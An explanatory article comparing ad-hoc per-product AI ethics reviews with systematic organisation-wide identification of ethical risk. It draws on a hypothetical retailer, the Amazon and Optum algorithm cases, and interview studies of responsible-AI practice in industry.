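# Per-product ethics reviews and the organisation-wide identification of ethical risk

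## What is a per-product ethics review, and what is the alternative?

Organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes carry out an ethics review to check whether a system could treat people badly, in addition to checking whether it works and is lawful. Some hold one conversation before a launch, others follow a written procedure, and others try to keep track of every AI and data system they have, including those in departments such as recruitment and advertising that do not see themselves as building technology.

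A hypothetical furniture retailer with a few thousand staff has built a chatbot to answer customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. A week before the launch, a product manager worries that it will give confident but wrong answers to people waiting for their money, so she calls an afternoon meeting with two engineers and a company lawyer. They agree that the chatbot will pass refund disputes to a member of staff, but nobody writes down what they considered. In the same month, the human resources (HR) department starts using a vendor's tool to score job applicants' CVs, and the marketing department runs a model that picks which customers see offers of store credit. The CV tool may score women below equally qualified men, and the marketing model may have learned that people who are short of money respond best to credit. Nobody raises either concern, because HR and marketing do not regard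 these systems as products, and the people who met about the chatbot do not know the systems exist.

All three systems carry *ethical risk*, the chance that a product, tool or practice wrongs or harms people, whether or not it breaks a law. Engineers define the idea more technically. As Winfield and Winkle explain in *RoboTed* (2020), the British robotics standard BS 8611 defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is anything that could cause such a harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. For the retailer's chatbot, the hazard is that it sounds certain when it is wrong, and the harm is that a customer gives up on a refund. The size of the risk depends on how many customers ask and how much they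 stand to lose. Because the standard defines harm in terms of well-being, it can miss wrongs that leave people no worse off. A company wrongs an applicant if it marks her down for her sex, even if she never learns of it and soon finds a better job.

The retailer has three *uses* of AI, where a use is one team applying an AI or data system to one purpose. One product can have many uses. If HR staff began to summarise staff appraisals with the chatbot's language model, the company would have a new use, with different people at risk, without having bought or built anything.

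The meeting about the chatbot was an *ad-hoc review*, an ethics check held when someone raises a concern, with no fixed trigger, method or record. It was also a *per-product review* because it covered only one product. The alternative is *systematic identification*, a standing process that covers all departments and applies the same triggers, questions and records to each use. Under such a process, HR would have had to declare the CV tool when buying it, and marketing would have had to answer the same opening questions about its model. The retailer would still review single products in depth, but it would know which ones needed it.

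### Ad hoc or procedural, one product or the whole organisation

The chatbot meeting was improvised and covered only one product. These are separate faults, and fixing one does not fix the other.

Winfield and Winkle show that a review of one product can be thorough, using a robot teddy bear of their own invention. The bear has cameras for eyes, an internet connection, a chatbot, and a "child minder" function that lets parents watch, listen and speak through it. The review covers thirteen hazards under four headings (physical, psychological, privacy and security, environmental), rates the risk from each as high, medium or low, and proposes design changes. Some changes are small, such as having the bear announce that it needs to sleep, to limit obsessive play, but others are larger. A child might confide in the bear without knowing that her parents are listening, and parents might come to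 rely on the bear to look after her. Winfield and Winkle consider the second danger so serious that they recommend removing the child-minder function. They also find hazards that the standard does not list, such as the lack of a data log for investigating accidents.

The exercise shows what a method can do, but not how well it works on a real product under a deadline, because the same two people invented the toy and assessed it. They concede that the process is subjective and may not expose every risk, and they advise design teams to bring in psychologists and a varied group of users. Even a perfect assessment of the bear would not identify ethical risks in the software its manufacturer uses to hire designers.

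Governments have similar written procedures. In its *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, last updated in December 2025, the UK Government asks public-sector teams to work through seven principles together while they plan, run and evaluate a project, to return to them when the project changes, and to record their decisions in a self-assessment tool. This per-product review improves on the retailer's meeting by having a fixed method and a record, but it still depends on each team knowing that the framework applies to its work.

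Conversely, a company can apply a rule to every department without examining any individual tool. Reid Blackman, a consultant on AI ethics, described a case in *Why Traditional AI Risk Frameworks Are Breaking Down*, a 2026 podcast interview from People Managing People. When he mentioned AI that scores CVs during a talk to staff at a large biotechnology company, a compliance employee typed into the chat that company policy banned all use of AI in hiring. A company may have good reasons for such a ban, and it does stop a biased CV tool. Read literally, though, it also stops a program that finds a free hour for an interview, and the company does not learn which hiring tools would have been dangerous.

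A review can be limited to one issue as well as to one product. In Pondering AI's *Practical Ethics with Reid Blackman*, Blackman complained of a "whack-a-mole" habit in which people discuss bias after a bias scandal, then turn to unexplainable models when one makes the news. A company with this habit could check every system for bias and still miss a marketing model that exploits people in debt.

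### Where the argument comes from

The case against per-product reviews, in the form in which it usually circulates, goes back to an article by Blackman, a former philosophy professor who founded the consultancy Virtue. Harvard Business Review published it on October 15, 2020 under the title *A Practical Guide to Building Ethical AI*. It contains three claims:

- Most companies dealt with data and AI ethics through "ad-hoc discussions on a per-product basis", and for want of a clear protocol their teams overlooked risks, scrambled to fix problems as they came up, or hoped the problems would resolve themselves.
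- Companies that tried to act at scale tended to adopt "strict, imprecise, and overly broad policies", which led to false positives and stalled production.
- A company therefore needs to identify ethical risks systematically and exhaustively throughout the organisation, "from IT to HR to marketing to product and beyond".

Blackman added that outside vendors make the first two problems far worse, because a vendor may not have thought about ethics at all. The retailer's CV tool is an example of this.

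A *false positive* is a use that the process flags as a serious ethical risk although it is not one. For example, if the retailer required a full ethics review of everything that touches customer data, it would hold up a model that forecasts how many sofas each warehouse needs. A *false negative* is a use with a serious ethical risk that the process does not flag. The CV tool is a false negative even though no reviewer ever looked at it. The term is narrower in medicine, where a test can miss a disease only in a patient who takes the test. The wider sense is the one that matters for an organisation, because applicants are no better off when nobody reviewed the tool than when a reviewer wrongly passed it. Blackman thus objects to ad-hoc discussion mainly because it produces false negatives, and to broad policies because they produce false positives. A company that widens its rules to reduce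 false negatives will usually get more false positives.

Blackman put no number on "most companies" in the first claim. The closest figure from that time comes from *Management Structures and Functions* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2024), a chapter based on interviews and a survey from the years just before his article. In the 2019 survey, over 40% of respondents said their company had only an informal process for identifying ethical risks, or none, while 33% reported formal review by a committee. The survey had only about fifty respondents, and Hirsch and colleagues think it over-represented companies that took data ethics seriously, so the share without a formal process was probably higher among companies at large. This evidence makes "most" plausible but does not establish it. The figures also do not separate companies that looked at one product at a time from those that looked more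 widely. Moreover, the claim describes 2020. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reports that early practice was often "ad hoc and improvised" but that studies since 2023 show a clear shift towards formal procedures.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, objected that a company could follow all of the article's steps and end up with a risk-management framework that has nothing really to do with ethics. The objection has some merit, because Blackman opened with the reputational, regulatory and legal risks to companies. He has since explained that he prefers the phrase "AI ethical risk" to "AI ethics" partly because businesses already understand the language of risk. In the same interview he also gave a moral reason, that avoiding harm has to come before doing good. In most scandals the danger to the company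 follows from the danger to the public, so it makes little difference which of the two a company considers. The difference matters when the victims never find out. A rejected applicant does not see the other candidates' scores, so a biased CV tool may threaten her badly and the retailer's reputation hardly at all. A company that ranks its risks by likely headlines will put that tool near the bottom of the list, so the definition of ethical risk has to refer to the people whom the use affects.

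Blackman has changed his mind about part of the remedy. In *Organizations Aren't Ready for the Risks of Agentic AI* (2025) he argued that existing risk frameworks were mainly suited to narrow AI (systems that do one task). By 2026 he was calling the standard approach broken, though he had defended it in a book. In the People Managing People interview he said that a large company needs at least nine months, and often a year or two, to pass an enterprise-wide policy. One client was still explaining its new policy to departments, the most robust he had worked on, when the arrival of AI agents made it out of date. These agents are language models that connect to other software and choose their own steps towards a goal. A fixed list of procedures also fails, because it may not match what a given agent needs. Of twenty procedures, he suggested, ten might be irrelevant, and another ten that the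 agent needed would be missing.

He now recommends asking three questions: what are the ethical nightmares, what resources do we have to avoid them, and how will we train people to use those resources? A team can ask them about a single AI system, a department about its own work, or the executives about the whole company, without waiting for the board. This resembles the per-product discussions he criticised in 2020, but with much less improvisation because the questions are the same each time. He still wants everyone in the organisation to learn them, though he no longer thinks a central policy must come first. The drawback is that coverage then depends on which department heads choose to begin, so the retailer's marketing department might be left out.

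### Ethics, legal, privacy and security reviews

Reviews by a company's lawyers, privacy office and security team each cover only part of the ethical risk in its systems. A company that already reviews many of its systems this way may still reasonably doubt that it needs anything more.

In a legal review, lawyers ask whether a use complies with the law, but many harmful uses do comply. Speaking to the software company SAP for *Giving AI a moral compass*, Blackman gave the example of recommendation engines that promote disinformation about elections. He also gave an example of the law preventing a company from acting more fairly. A bank that wants its mortgage model to approve applicants more fairly may have to take race or gender into account, which, on his account, anti-discrimination law forbids. The bank has to obey the law, so an ethics review can only point out the conflict. Dennis Hirsch,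 the law professor who began the research behind the 2019 survey, found that companies used the term "data ethics" to mean going beyond legal requirements to reduce risk to individuals and society, rather than adhering to a school of moral philosophy.

Privacy reviewers ask what personal data a system collects, whether people know and have agreed, and whether the company uses the data only for its stated purpose. Hirsch reports that the companies in the study found this insufficient because bias and manipulation are not privacy violations, and because consent does little to protect people who cannot know what an analyst could infer from their data. A customer of the furniture retailer may agree to the use of her purchase history without suspecting that it reveals money trouble. Even so, most of the companies that Hirsch and colleagues interviewed had made the privacy office responsible for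 ethics, "more by default than by design", because staff already took their awkward questions there.

Security reviewers ask whether an outsider could break in, steal data or take control. Their work overlaps with ethics when a break-in would hurt someone. Winfield and Winkle list weak security among the teddy bear's hazards because a hacker could speak through the toy and terrify a child. But even a perfectly secure bear could lead a child to believe that it loves her.

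To handle the overlap, the UK Government has its teams consider safety, security and privacy "through an ethical lens" but keeps the specialist reviews. A team must still carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. It must also consider and document effects on equality, often in a separate equality impact assessment. These reviews can conflict. For example, a company may need to collect applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a CV tool disadvantages an ethnic group, but a privacy reviewer would normally prefer it not to hold that data. Under the framework, the team weighs this trade-off with advice from the people affected and with reference to human rights law.

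The retailer's marketing model could pass the other three reviews. The customers may have consented, the database may be secure, and the law may allow a shop to offer credit to people who are likely to accept it. In an ethics review, someone would ask whether the shop should seek out the people who can least afford the debt, but nobody at the retailer currently has that job.

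## Why do case-by-case reviews miss risks?

A review catches a risk only if the use is among those the company thinks of reviewing, somebody raises it, and the reviewer recognises the problem. Nobody at the furniture retailer decided to exempt the marketing model from review, but neither it nor the CV tool was among the uses the company thought of reviewing, so the skill of the people who met about the chatbot made no difference to either.

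Because all three things must happen, their chances multiply:

share of risky uses caught = share in scope × share of those raised × chance that a reviewer spots the problem

Suppose the retailer grows to have a few hundred uses, of which 20 carry a serious ethical risk. Half of the 20 are in departments that hold reviews, staff raise 60% of those for review, and reviewers spot the problem in 70% of the cases raised. These numbers are invented to illustrate where risks are missed.

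| Arrangement | In scope | Raised | Spotted | Caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-hoc reviews | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, with better reviewers | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| The same, with perfect reviewers | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Every department in scope, most uses raised | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 12.6 |
| The same, with overworked reviewers | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 7.2 |

The retailer initially catches about 4 of its 20 risky uses. Better reviewers would catch about 5, and even perfect ones would catch only 6, because the other 14 never reach them. If the company covered every department and staff raised 90% of the risky uses, the original reviewers would catch about 13. They would also have far more cases to read and might review each one less well. But in this example, their chance of spotting a problem would have to fall from 70% to about 23% before the company was again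 catching only about 4.

If instead 90% of the risky uses were already in scope and staff raised 90% of those, the retailer would catch about 11 and would gain most by training its reviewers. A company that reviews case by case cannot easily tell which situation it is in, because at best it has records only of the uses it reviewed.

### Uses that never reach a reviewer

Staff often do not think of the tools they use as products, or even as algorithms. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide based on work with dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, warns that people may not be aware that they use risk scores, and that organisations often have no central place to look for their algorithms and no log of past ones. It therefore defines an algorithm broadly, as any quantitative information presented to a decision-maker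 to inform a decision. This definition covers a flag on patients who are likely to miss an appointment. A clinic that double-books those patients has not launched a product, so a per-product review may miss the risk that some of them wait longer or lose their slot.

A company with limited time for reviews can sensibly start with the products it sells, since those reach the most people. But if it reviews only those, it can miss risks in its internal tools, which are often used to decide who gets a job, a shift or a loan. A single error in one of these tools can harm a person more than many bad chatbot answers would.

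Even when a use is plainly in scope, an ad-hoc review depends on an employee noticing the harm, believing it is their business, and expecting colleagues to listen, often as a launch date approaches. The people most likely to object, such as rejected applicants, do not work for the organisation. Employees' concern also depends on how a use looks. Staff would argue about a face-recognition camera at the shop entrance, but probably not about a column of scores in a spreadsheet.

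Still, worried employees know things that a form cannot capture, and compulsory forms can discourage them from thinking. In his Pondering AI interview, Blackman said that data scientists who regard an ethics programme as public relations will do the bare minimum to tick the box. A company can keep letting employees raise concerns voluntarily and also require checks in set cases, such as a short check of anything that scores individual people, even if nobody is worried.

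### Late, inconsistent and forgotten reviews

Teams often make the most important choices about a system first. In the project's first week, the retailer's marketing team decided that its model would predict which customers would accept an offer of credit, rather than which customers could comfortably repay. By the launch, the team had gathered data, written software and promised sales figures based on that choice. A reviewer who objected at that stage would be asking the company to discard months of work, so she would probably settle for a warning in small print.

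Reviewing late has advantages. Some faults appear only when there is something to test, and some fixes are easy to make at any stage. The retailer improved its chatbot a week before launch by having it pass refund disputes to staff. A late reviewer can often add such a safeguard, but will find it much harder to change the system's purpose.

Separate reviewers may also judge similar cases differently. In the *Farsight* (2024) user study, seven raters scored the likelihood and severity of 895 distinct harms that AI applications might cause, with three raters assigned to each harm. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

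Using expert reviewers does not necessarily help. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated the same AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. Agreement was lowest on whether the AI kept to proper boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers, where one expert tended to score high when the others scored low. The researchers attribute this to principled differences over what such an AI should do, so more careful reading would not have removed it. Two teams that consult different experts could therefore get opposite but well-reasoned verdicts on the same chatbot.

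The raters in both studies shared a scale and still disagreed, so a company will not get consistent verdicts by giving everyone the same central form. Disagreement about scores also does not always change the decision. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes 14 hospitals that sought ethics approval for the same standard research protocol. Thirteen held their own review, and all 14 gave approval without asking for revisions. That was evidently an easy case. On hard cases, a shared process helps mainly because somebody can compare two conflicting verdicts and decide which one the company will follow next time.

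Case-by-case reviews can miss risks when nobody records earlier decisions and the reasons for them. Suppose a retailer's customer chatbot hands refund disputes to staff because it can give confident wrong answers, but nobody writes that reason down. If HR launches a chatbot six months later to answer employees' questions about sick pay, it may have the same problem, and HR will find out from an employee who has lost money. In a small office, colleagues may pass the reason on in conversation. In a large company, HR may never hear it, or may hear only a crude rule that chatbots must never discuss money.

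### Systems that change and systems that combine

A reviewer approves a system as it is on the day of the review. Later, the retailer's engineers may connect the chatbot to the payment system, the supplier may replace the language model inside it, or customers may start asking it about their debts. None of these changes looks like a product launch, so none prompts a new review. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend that a named senior "steward" keep the list of algorithms current and conduct recurring audits.

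A per-product review can deal with much of the risk that arises after approval without an organisation-wide process. Reviewers can set an expiry date on their approval, and the UK Government's framework already has teams return to its principles when a project changes. But ad-hoc reviews usually set no expiry date, and even when they do, someone must still be responsible for the system when that date arrives.

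Reviewers of single products have a harder problem with risks that no single product contains. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that two systems can each be fair and yet produce unfair results together. They use a definition called individual fairness. Let *D(u,v)* measure, from 0 to 1, how much two people *u* and *v* differ in ways that matter for a task. A system that gives them a good outcome with probabilities *p(u)* and *p(v)* is fair if

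|*p(u)* − *p(v)*| ≤ *D(u,v)*

for every pair of people. Two people who are equally suited to a job must therefore have the same chance of seeing the advert for it.

Suppose the retailer's website has one banner, which can show either a job advert or a sofa advert. Anna and Beth are equally qualified for the job, so the job system requests the banner with probability 0.5 for each of them. Anna has been looking at sofas and Beth has not, so the sofa system requests it with probability 0.8 for Anna and 0.2 for Beth. Each system is fair on its own, and a reviewer could reasonably approve it. When both systems request the banner, the sofa advert wins because it earns more. Anna therefore sees the job advert with probability (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1, and Beth with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4, so Beth is four times as likely to learn of the job. If women browse furniture more than men do, the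 company will also advertise its jobs mainly to men.

Changing the rule for ties does not solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento show that for any two tasks on which people differ, and for any tie-breaking rule, some pair of individually fair systems will combine unfairly. The theorem does not establish how often this happens. Dwork and Ilvento believe it is common, and cite work by Lambrecht and Tucker in which adverts meant to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because other advertisers competed for certain groups. Systems that look unfair alone can also form a fair whole, so a reviewer who sees only the individual systems can also raise false alarms.

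As a remedy, they also propose that the company pick one of the two adverts at random and run only that advert's system. If it uses a fair coin, Anna and Beth each see the job advert with probability 0.25. Neither system has to change, but the retailer sells fewer sofas and the banner is sometimes left empty. Only someone with authority over the whole website can make that trade-off, and someone must first notice that the two systems compete.

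Risks also add up across unrelated products. If a company has 100 products, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious ethical failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though every team can truthfully report that its own product is 99% safe. To keep the total chance down to 5%, each product's risk would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Real risks are rarely independent. If many of the products rely on one supplier's model, the chance of at least one failure is lower than 63%, but a single fault could harm the users of all of them at once. By estimating the combined risk, the company can judge whether a limit that seems strict for one product is strict enough for all 100.

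### Amazon's hiring tool

Writers who call for ethics programmes often cite Amazon's abandoned recruitment software, as Blackman did in his Harvard Business Review article. The original account, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Reuters, 2018), relies on five anonymous people familiar with the work.

In 2014 Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh to build software that would give job applicants one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them on CVs from the previous ten years, most of which came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The system marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also gave higher scores to CVs with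 verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in some other way. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Amazon's hiring software is a weak example of a missed risk, because the company's own specialists found the bias within about a year. A systematic process might have helped them find it sooner, since a standard question about whose records the training data contained would have exposed the imbalance before anyone built 500 models. But it would not have saved the project. Blackman wrote that the engineers gave up because they could not build a model that did not systematically discriminate against women. Dastin's sources also described a more basic failure, in which the software often recommended unqualified people and returned results "almost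 at random".

What happened between the discovery and the end of the project is less clear. According to the sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin does not report whether they kept looking after 2015. If they did, Amazon failed to control a risk it knew about, because it let recruiters keep seeing the rankings.

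Amazon kept some of what it had learned. It used a much reduced version of the software for chores such as deleting duplicate profiles, and one source said a new team in Edinburgh would try automated screening again, with a focus on diversity. Meanwhile, other employers were building similar tools, and the public first heard of Amazon's experience when Reuters reported it in October 2018.

### Optum's health algorithm

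The American company Optum sold hospitals an algorithm with a fault that was much harder to see. Hospitals used it to find patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically marked patients for enrolment if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

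Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

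The developers had excluded race from the data. The bias came from their choice to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. An accurate forecast of spending would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

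The algorithm would have passed a conventional fairness check because it did not use race and predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. If every hospital had run that check on every algorithm, each would have approved this one and fully documented its approval. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so the error reflected industry practice as much as one company's oversight.

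In the playbook that grew out of this research, Obermeyer and colleagues likewise conclude that basic checks cannot reveal that an algorithm has the wrong target. A person has to state what it ought to predict, in this case the need for care, and compare that with what it does predict. An organisation with a systematic process could ask the owner of every algorithm to make this comparison, which would make it much more likely that someone does. But to make it well, the owner has to know why a sick person might have low healthcare costs. *Why You Need an AI Ethics Committee*, Blackman's argument for expert committees, opens with this case, but a committee that examined only accuracy and the use of race would also have missed the problem.

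Doctors, who considered patients one at a time, did not correct the algorithm's racial bias either. They may have judged each patient carefully, but the algorithm had already determined whom they considered. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. If the hospital had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, 26.9% would have been Black.

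The company's response shows that a late repair can work. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together with the researchers, it then replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, with the same data and training method.

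In public the company was more defensive. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. Two New York regulators had demanded that its parent, UnitedHealth Group, show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. The parent company replied that the study had confirmed the model was highly predictive of cost, Government Technology reports. That is correct, but hospitals were using the scores to decide who needed care, and accurate cost forecasts did not justify that use.

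### The defence of case-by-case judgement

The Optum case also supports people who distrust general procedures. A hospital could use the same cost forecast to plan its budget without wronging anyone. The forecast became unjust when hospitals used it to ration nursing care, and a reviewer could learn that only by examining that use. No list of forbidden techniques would have distinguished the two uses. Blackman accepts much of this. In the Pondering AI interview, he said that letting one value, such as privacy, override all others in every situation is a kind of fanaticism, and he argued that organisations must learn to handle moral grey areas. He also thinks that people can deliberate carefully and still reach a wrong conclusion, which no procedure will prevent.

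The argument from context supports examining each use closely, but not leaving to chance which uses get examined. If ethics lies in the details, there is all the more reason for someone to look at the details of the CV tool, which no one at the retailer has done.

Small firms have a better case for informality. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*, several members of an expert panel point out that many smaller companies cannot afford dedicated risk staff. Such companies may not need them. If a firm has five uses of AI and every employee knows about all five, then all five are in scope and staff will probably raise most of what troubles them. With the earlier numbers, 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.7 gives 63%, the same share that the large company reached by covering every department. Blackman likewise tells 50-person start-ups to skip the formal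 gap analysis of their procedures that he recommends to large companies.

A small firm can do a lot of harm with one product. When Dastin wrote about Amazon, the start-up HireVue was analysing applicants' speech and facial expressions in video interviews for customers that included Unilever and Hilton. HireVue's few employees might all have known about the product, but how many people it could wrong depended on how large the customers were. An informal discussion may be enough to find such a risk, but deciding what to do about it deserves more time and outside advice than a small firm would normally give it.

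More procedure also does not guarantee better conduct, which is why Downes objected to Blackman's steps. Downes accepted that businesses might want only a risk framework, but said that in that case "they shouldn't call it 'ethics'". Blackman prefers the language of risk, which has a practical advantage. He told Pondering AI that many businesses hear "ethics" as a call to be do-gooders, whereas they already have risk officers and risk categories.

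That is a good reason to expect more reviews, but the framing can also narrow what reviewers ask. In the Harvard Business Review article, Blackman contrasted academics, who ask "Should we do this?", with businesses, which ask how to avoid ethical risks "given that we are going to do this". A reviewer at the furniture retailer who started from the business question might cap the number of credit offers, state the interest rate more clearly and let customers opt out. Each step would reduce the company's exposure and do customers some good. But the company would still use the model to find people who are short of money, because the reviewer had assumed that it would.

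## What have studies inside companies found?

To learn how companies ordinarily review their AI, researchers have interviewed and surveyed the people who build and manage it. The earlier examples don't show this, since the furniture retailer is hypothetical and the Amazon and Optum cases became famous because something went wrong. Most of these researchers study *responsible AI*, the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and accountability in AI, which covers most of what an ethics review would examine.

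Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed papers, published from 2019 to August 2025, that report research with people working in industry. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 people on average, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two included a controlled experiment. The review therefore mainly summarises what staff told researchers about their work.

### From volunteers to formal roles

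In the studies published before 2023, Deng and colleagues mostly found improvised work by individual advocates. Developers came across bias by accident or discussed it informally with colleagues. Some employers told staff to respond to public scandals, and avoid them if possible, rather than look for problems. Teams often kept no proper record of how they chose their data and measures of success, so other teams could learn little from them.

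Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible-AI work voluntarily, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Most commonly, their organisations acted only under outside pressure, above all from the press. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use. A few organisations already had regular reviews. The researchers looked for people whose work touched on responsible AI, so the study missed companies where nobody did such work, and the average company in 2019 probably did less than those in the study.

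Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2021) gave a more favourable account of the same period in *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence*. The organisations in their ten case studies knew the ethical debate well and wanted to deal with problems before they arose. But they used only a small part of what the academic literature proposed, so organisations can have good intentions and still have the gaps that Rakova and colleagues describe.

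By 2022 some large companies had central programmes, but teams did not always know about them. *It is currently hodgepodge* (Varanasi and Goyal, 2023) reports interviews with 23 practitioners at 10 organisations, held between April and June 2022. The title quotes a manager who ran such a programme at a large technology company. Some teams came to her programme with a list of possible harms, others had hardly thought about the matter and came because someone had told them to, and others did not know the programme existed. In terms of the earlier calculation, such a programme can make a reviewer more likely to spot a problem without much increasing the share of risky uses that staff raise.

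Central direction also had a drawback, because teams often skipped any discussion of what their own product might do wrong when senior managers chose the priorities. One engineer said that others had settled the ethics before the project arrived. Teams without central direction could choose the concerns that suited their product, but they relied on a few overworked enthusiasts, and two of the practitioners said they had given up the work because of the strain.

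Since 2023, researchers have found more orderly arrangements. Deng and colleagues trace the change through three tasks:

- **Fairness testing.** Many teams now have an established procedure for checking whether a system treats groups differently, and some start when they first define the problem the system is meant to solve.
- **Explaining what a model does.** Some companies set formal requirements for this and check them in internal audits.
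- **Documentation.** Teams increasingly record failures that users report, and some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

Comparing earlier and later studies could mislead, since the later researchers may have spoken to better-organised companies. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. This supports the trend, although it is evidence of attitudes more than of what companies do.

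### Low priority, abstract rules and missing budgets

More formal processes have not made ethics work a priority. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies rank it below other AI development. The problem has persisted. Only 54 of the papers appeared before 2023, so even if all 54 mention it, more than 66 of the 107 later papers do too. Staff describe small teams, deadlines set by the people who build the models or product features, and resistance from leaders when a check would delay a launch.

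More than 100 papers report that tools and rules are too abstract for daily use. A survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, published in 2024, found that organisations struggled to apply published guidelines because the guidelines did not match the stages in which teams build AI. For instance, a rule that a system must be "fair" does not show the retailer's marketing team how to choose what its model should predict.

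Many staff also lack the training to use their tools. In a 2022 study, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. Removing a column doesn't ensure fairness, as Optum's algorithm was unfair even though it left out race. In another study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. A company that requires a fairness test but doesn't train its testers may therefore be wrongly assured that its model is fair, which can be worse than having no test if it ends the discussion.

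Money came up most often in Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*. They interviewed 11 people in Switzerland and held a workshop with 13 participants between June and September 2024. From these conversations they identified five kinds of obstacle:

- Companies often had no budget for the work, or underestimated how long it would take.
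- Responsibility was spread across legal, IT and other departments, with little involvement from top management.
- Staff were unsure what words such as "transparency" meant for their daily work, and technical staff lacked ways to measure them.
- Many companies preferred to wait and see what others did.
- Nobody knew how far the European Union's AI Act would apply in Switzerland, or whether a Swiss version would follow.

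Viganò and colleagues add that organisations tend to tackle the obstacles they can observe, such as a missing job description, and neglect vaguer ones that may matter just as much. Half of the eight organisations in the interviews sell consulting or compliance services. Their staff see inside many companies, but mainly ones that have asked for help, and they have a commercial interest in promoting the view that responsible AI takes time and expertise. Their reports of missing budgets are still credible, because Deng and colleagues found the same complaint among staff who had no such services to sell.

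### What this means for Blackman's claim

Blackman wrote in 2020 that most companies dealt with AI ethics through ad-hoc discussions of single products. The early interviews support the "ad-hoc" part for that period, but it no longer describes the companies that researchers have studied since 2023, many of which have formal roles, tests and records.

There is much less evidence that companies have moved beyond reviewing one product at a time. Deng and colleagues trace the change in three tasks, all of which teams usually carry out on a particular model or product. The furniture retailer could do all three for its chatbot and still not know about the CV tool in HR. Some companies do look beyond single products, through steering committees that span departments or ethical criteria for buying AI tools, but the review does not give the share that do.

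Researchers have also mostly spoken to the wrong people to answer this question. Deng and colleagues note that existing studies concentrate on machine-learning engineers, responsible-AI specialists and user researchers. Few cover legal, compliance or purchasing staff. These studies would rarely include an HR manager who buys a CV tool from a vendor, even though an organisation with good product reviews is most likely to miss ethical risks in purchases like this.

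### How many companies have a formal process?

McGrath, Hevner and de Vreede (2024), in *Managing Ethical Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Business Applications*, surveyed 206 people responsible for AI in American organisations that had at least 100 staff and were developing AI. They wanted to know whether these organisations handled ethical risk through *enterprise risk management*, the process a company uses to list, rate and deal with risks of all kinds, from bad debts to factory fires.

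Only 75 of the 206 respondents said their organisation used that process for AI. Twice as many, 150, said it used its technology risk processes, and 33 of the respondents reported both. McGrath and colleagues conclude that there are four gaps:

1. Organisations write ethical principles but do not turn them into daily practice.
2. They assess AI systems at fixed times, although the systems and their surroundings keep changing.
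3. Their risk processes concentrate on economic risks and neglect ethical ones.
4. When they find an ethical risk, they have no solution ready.

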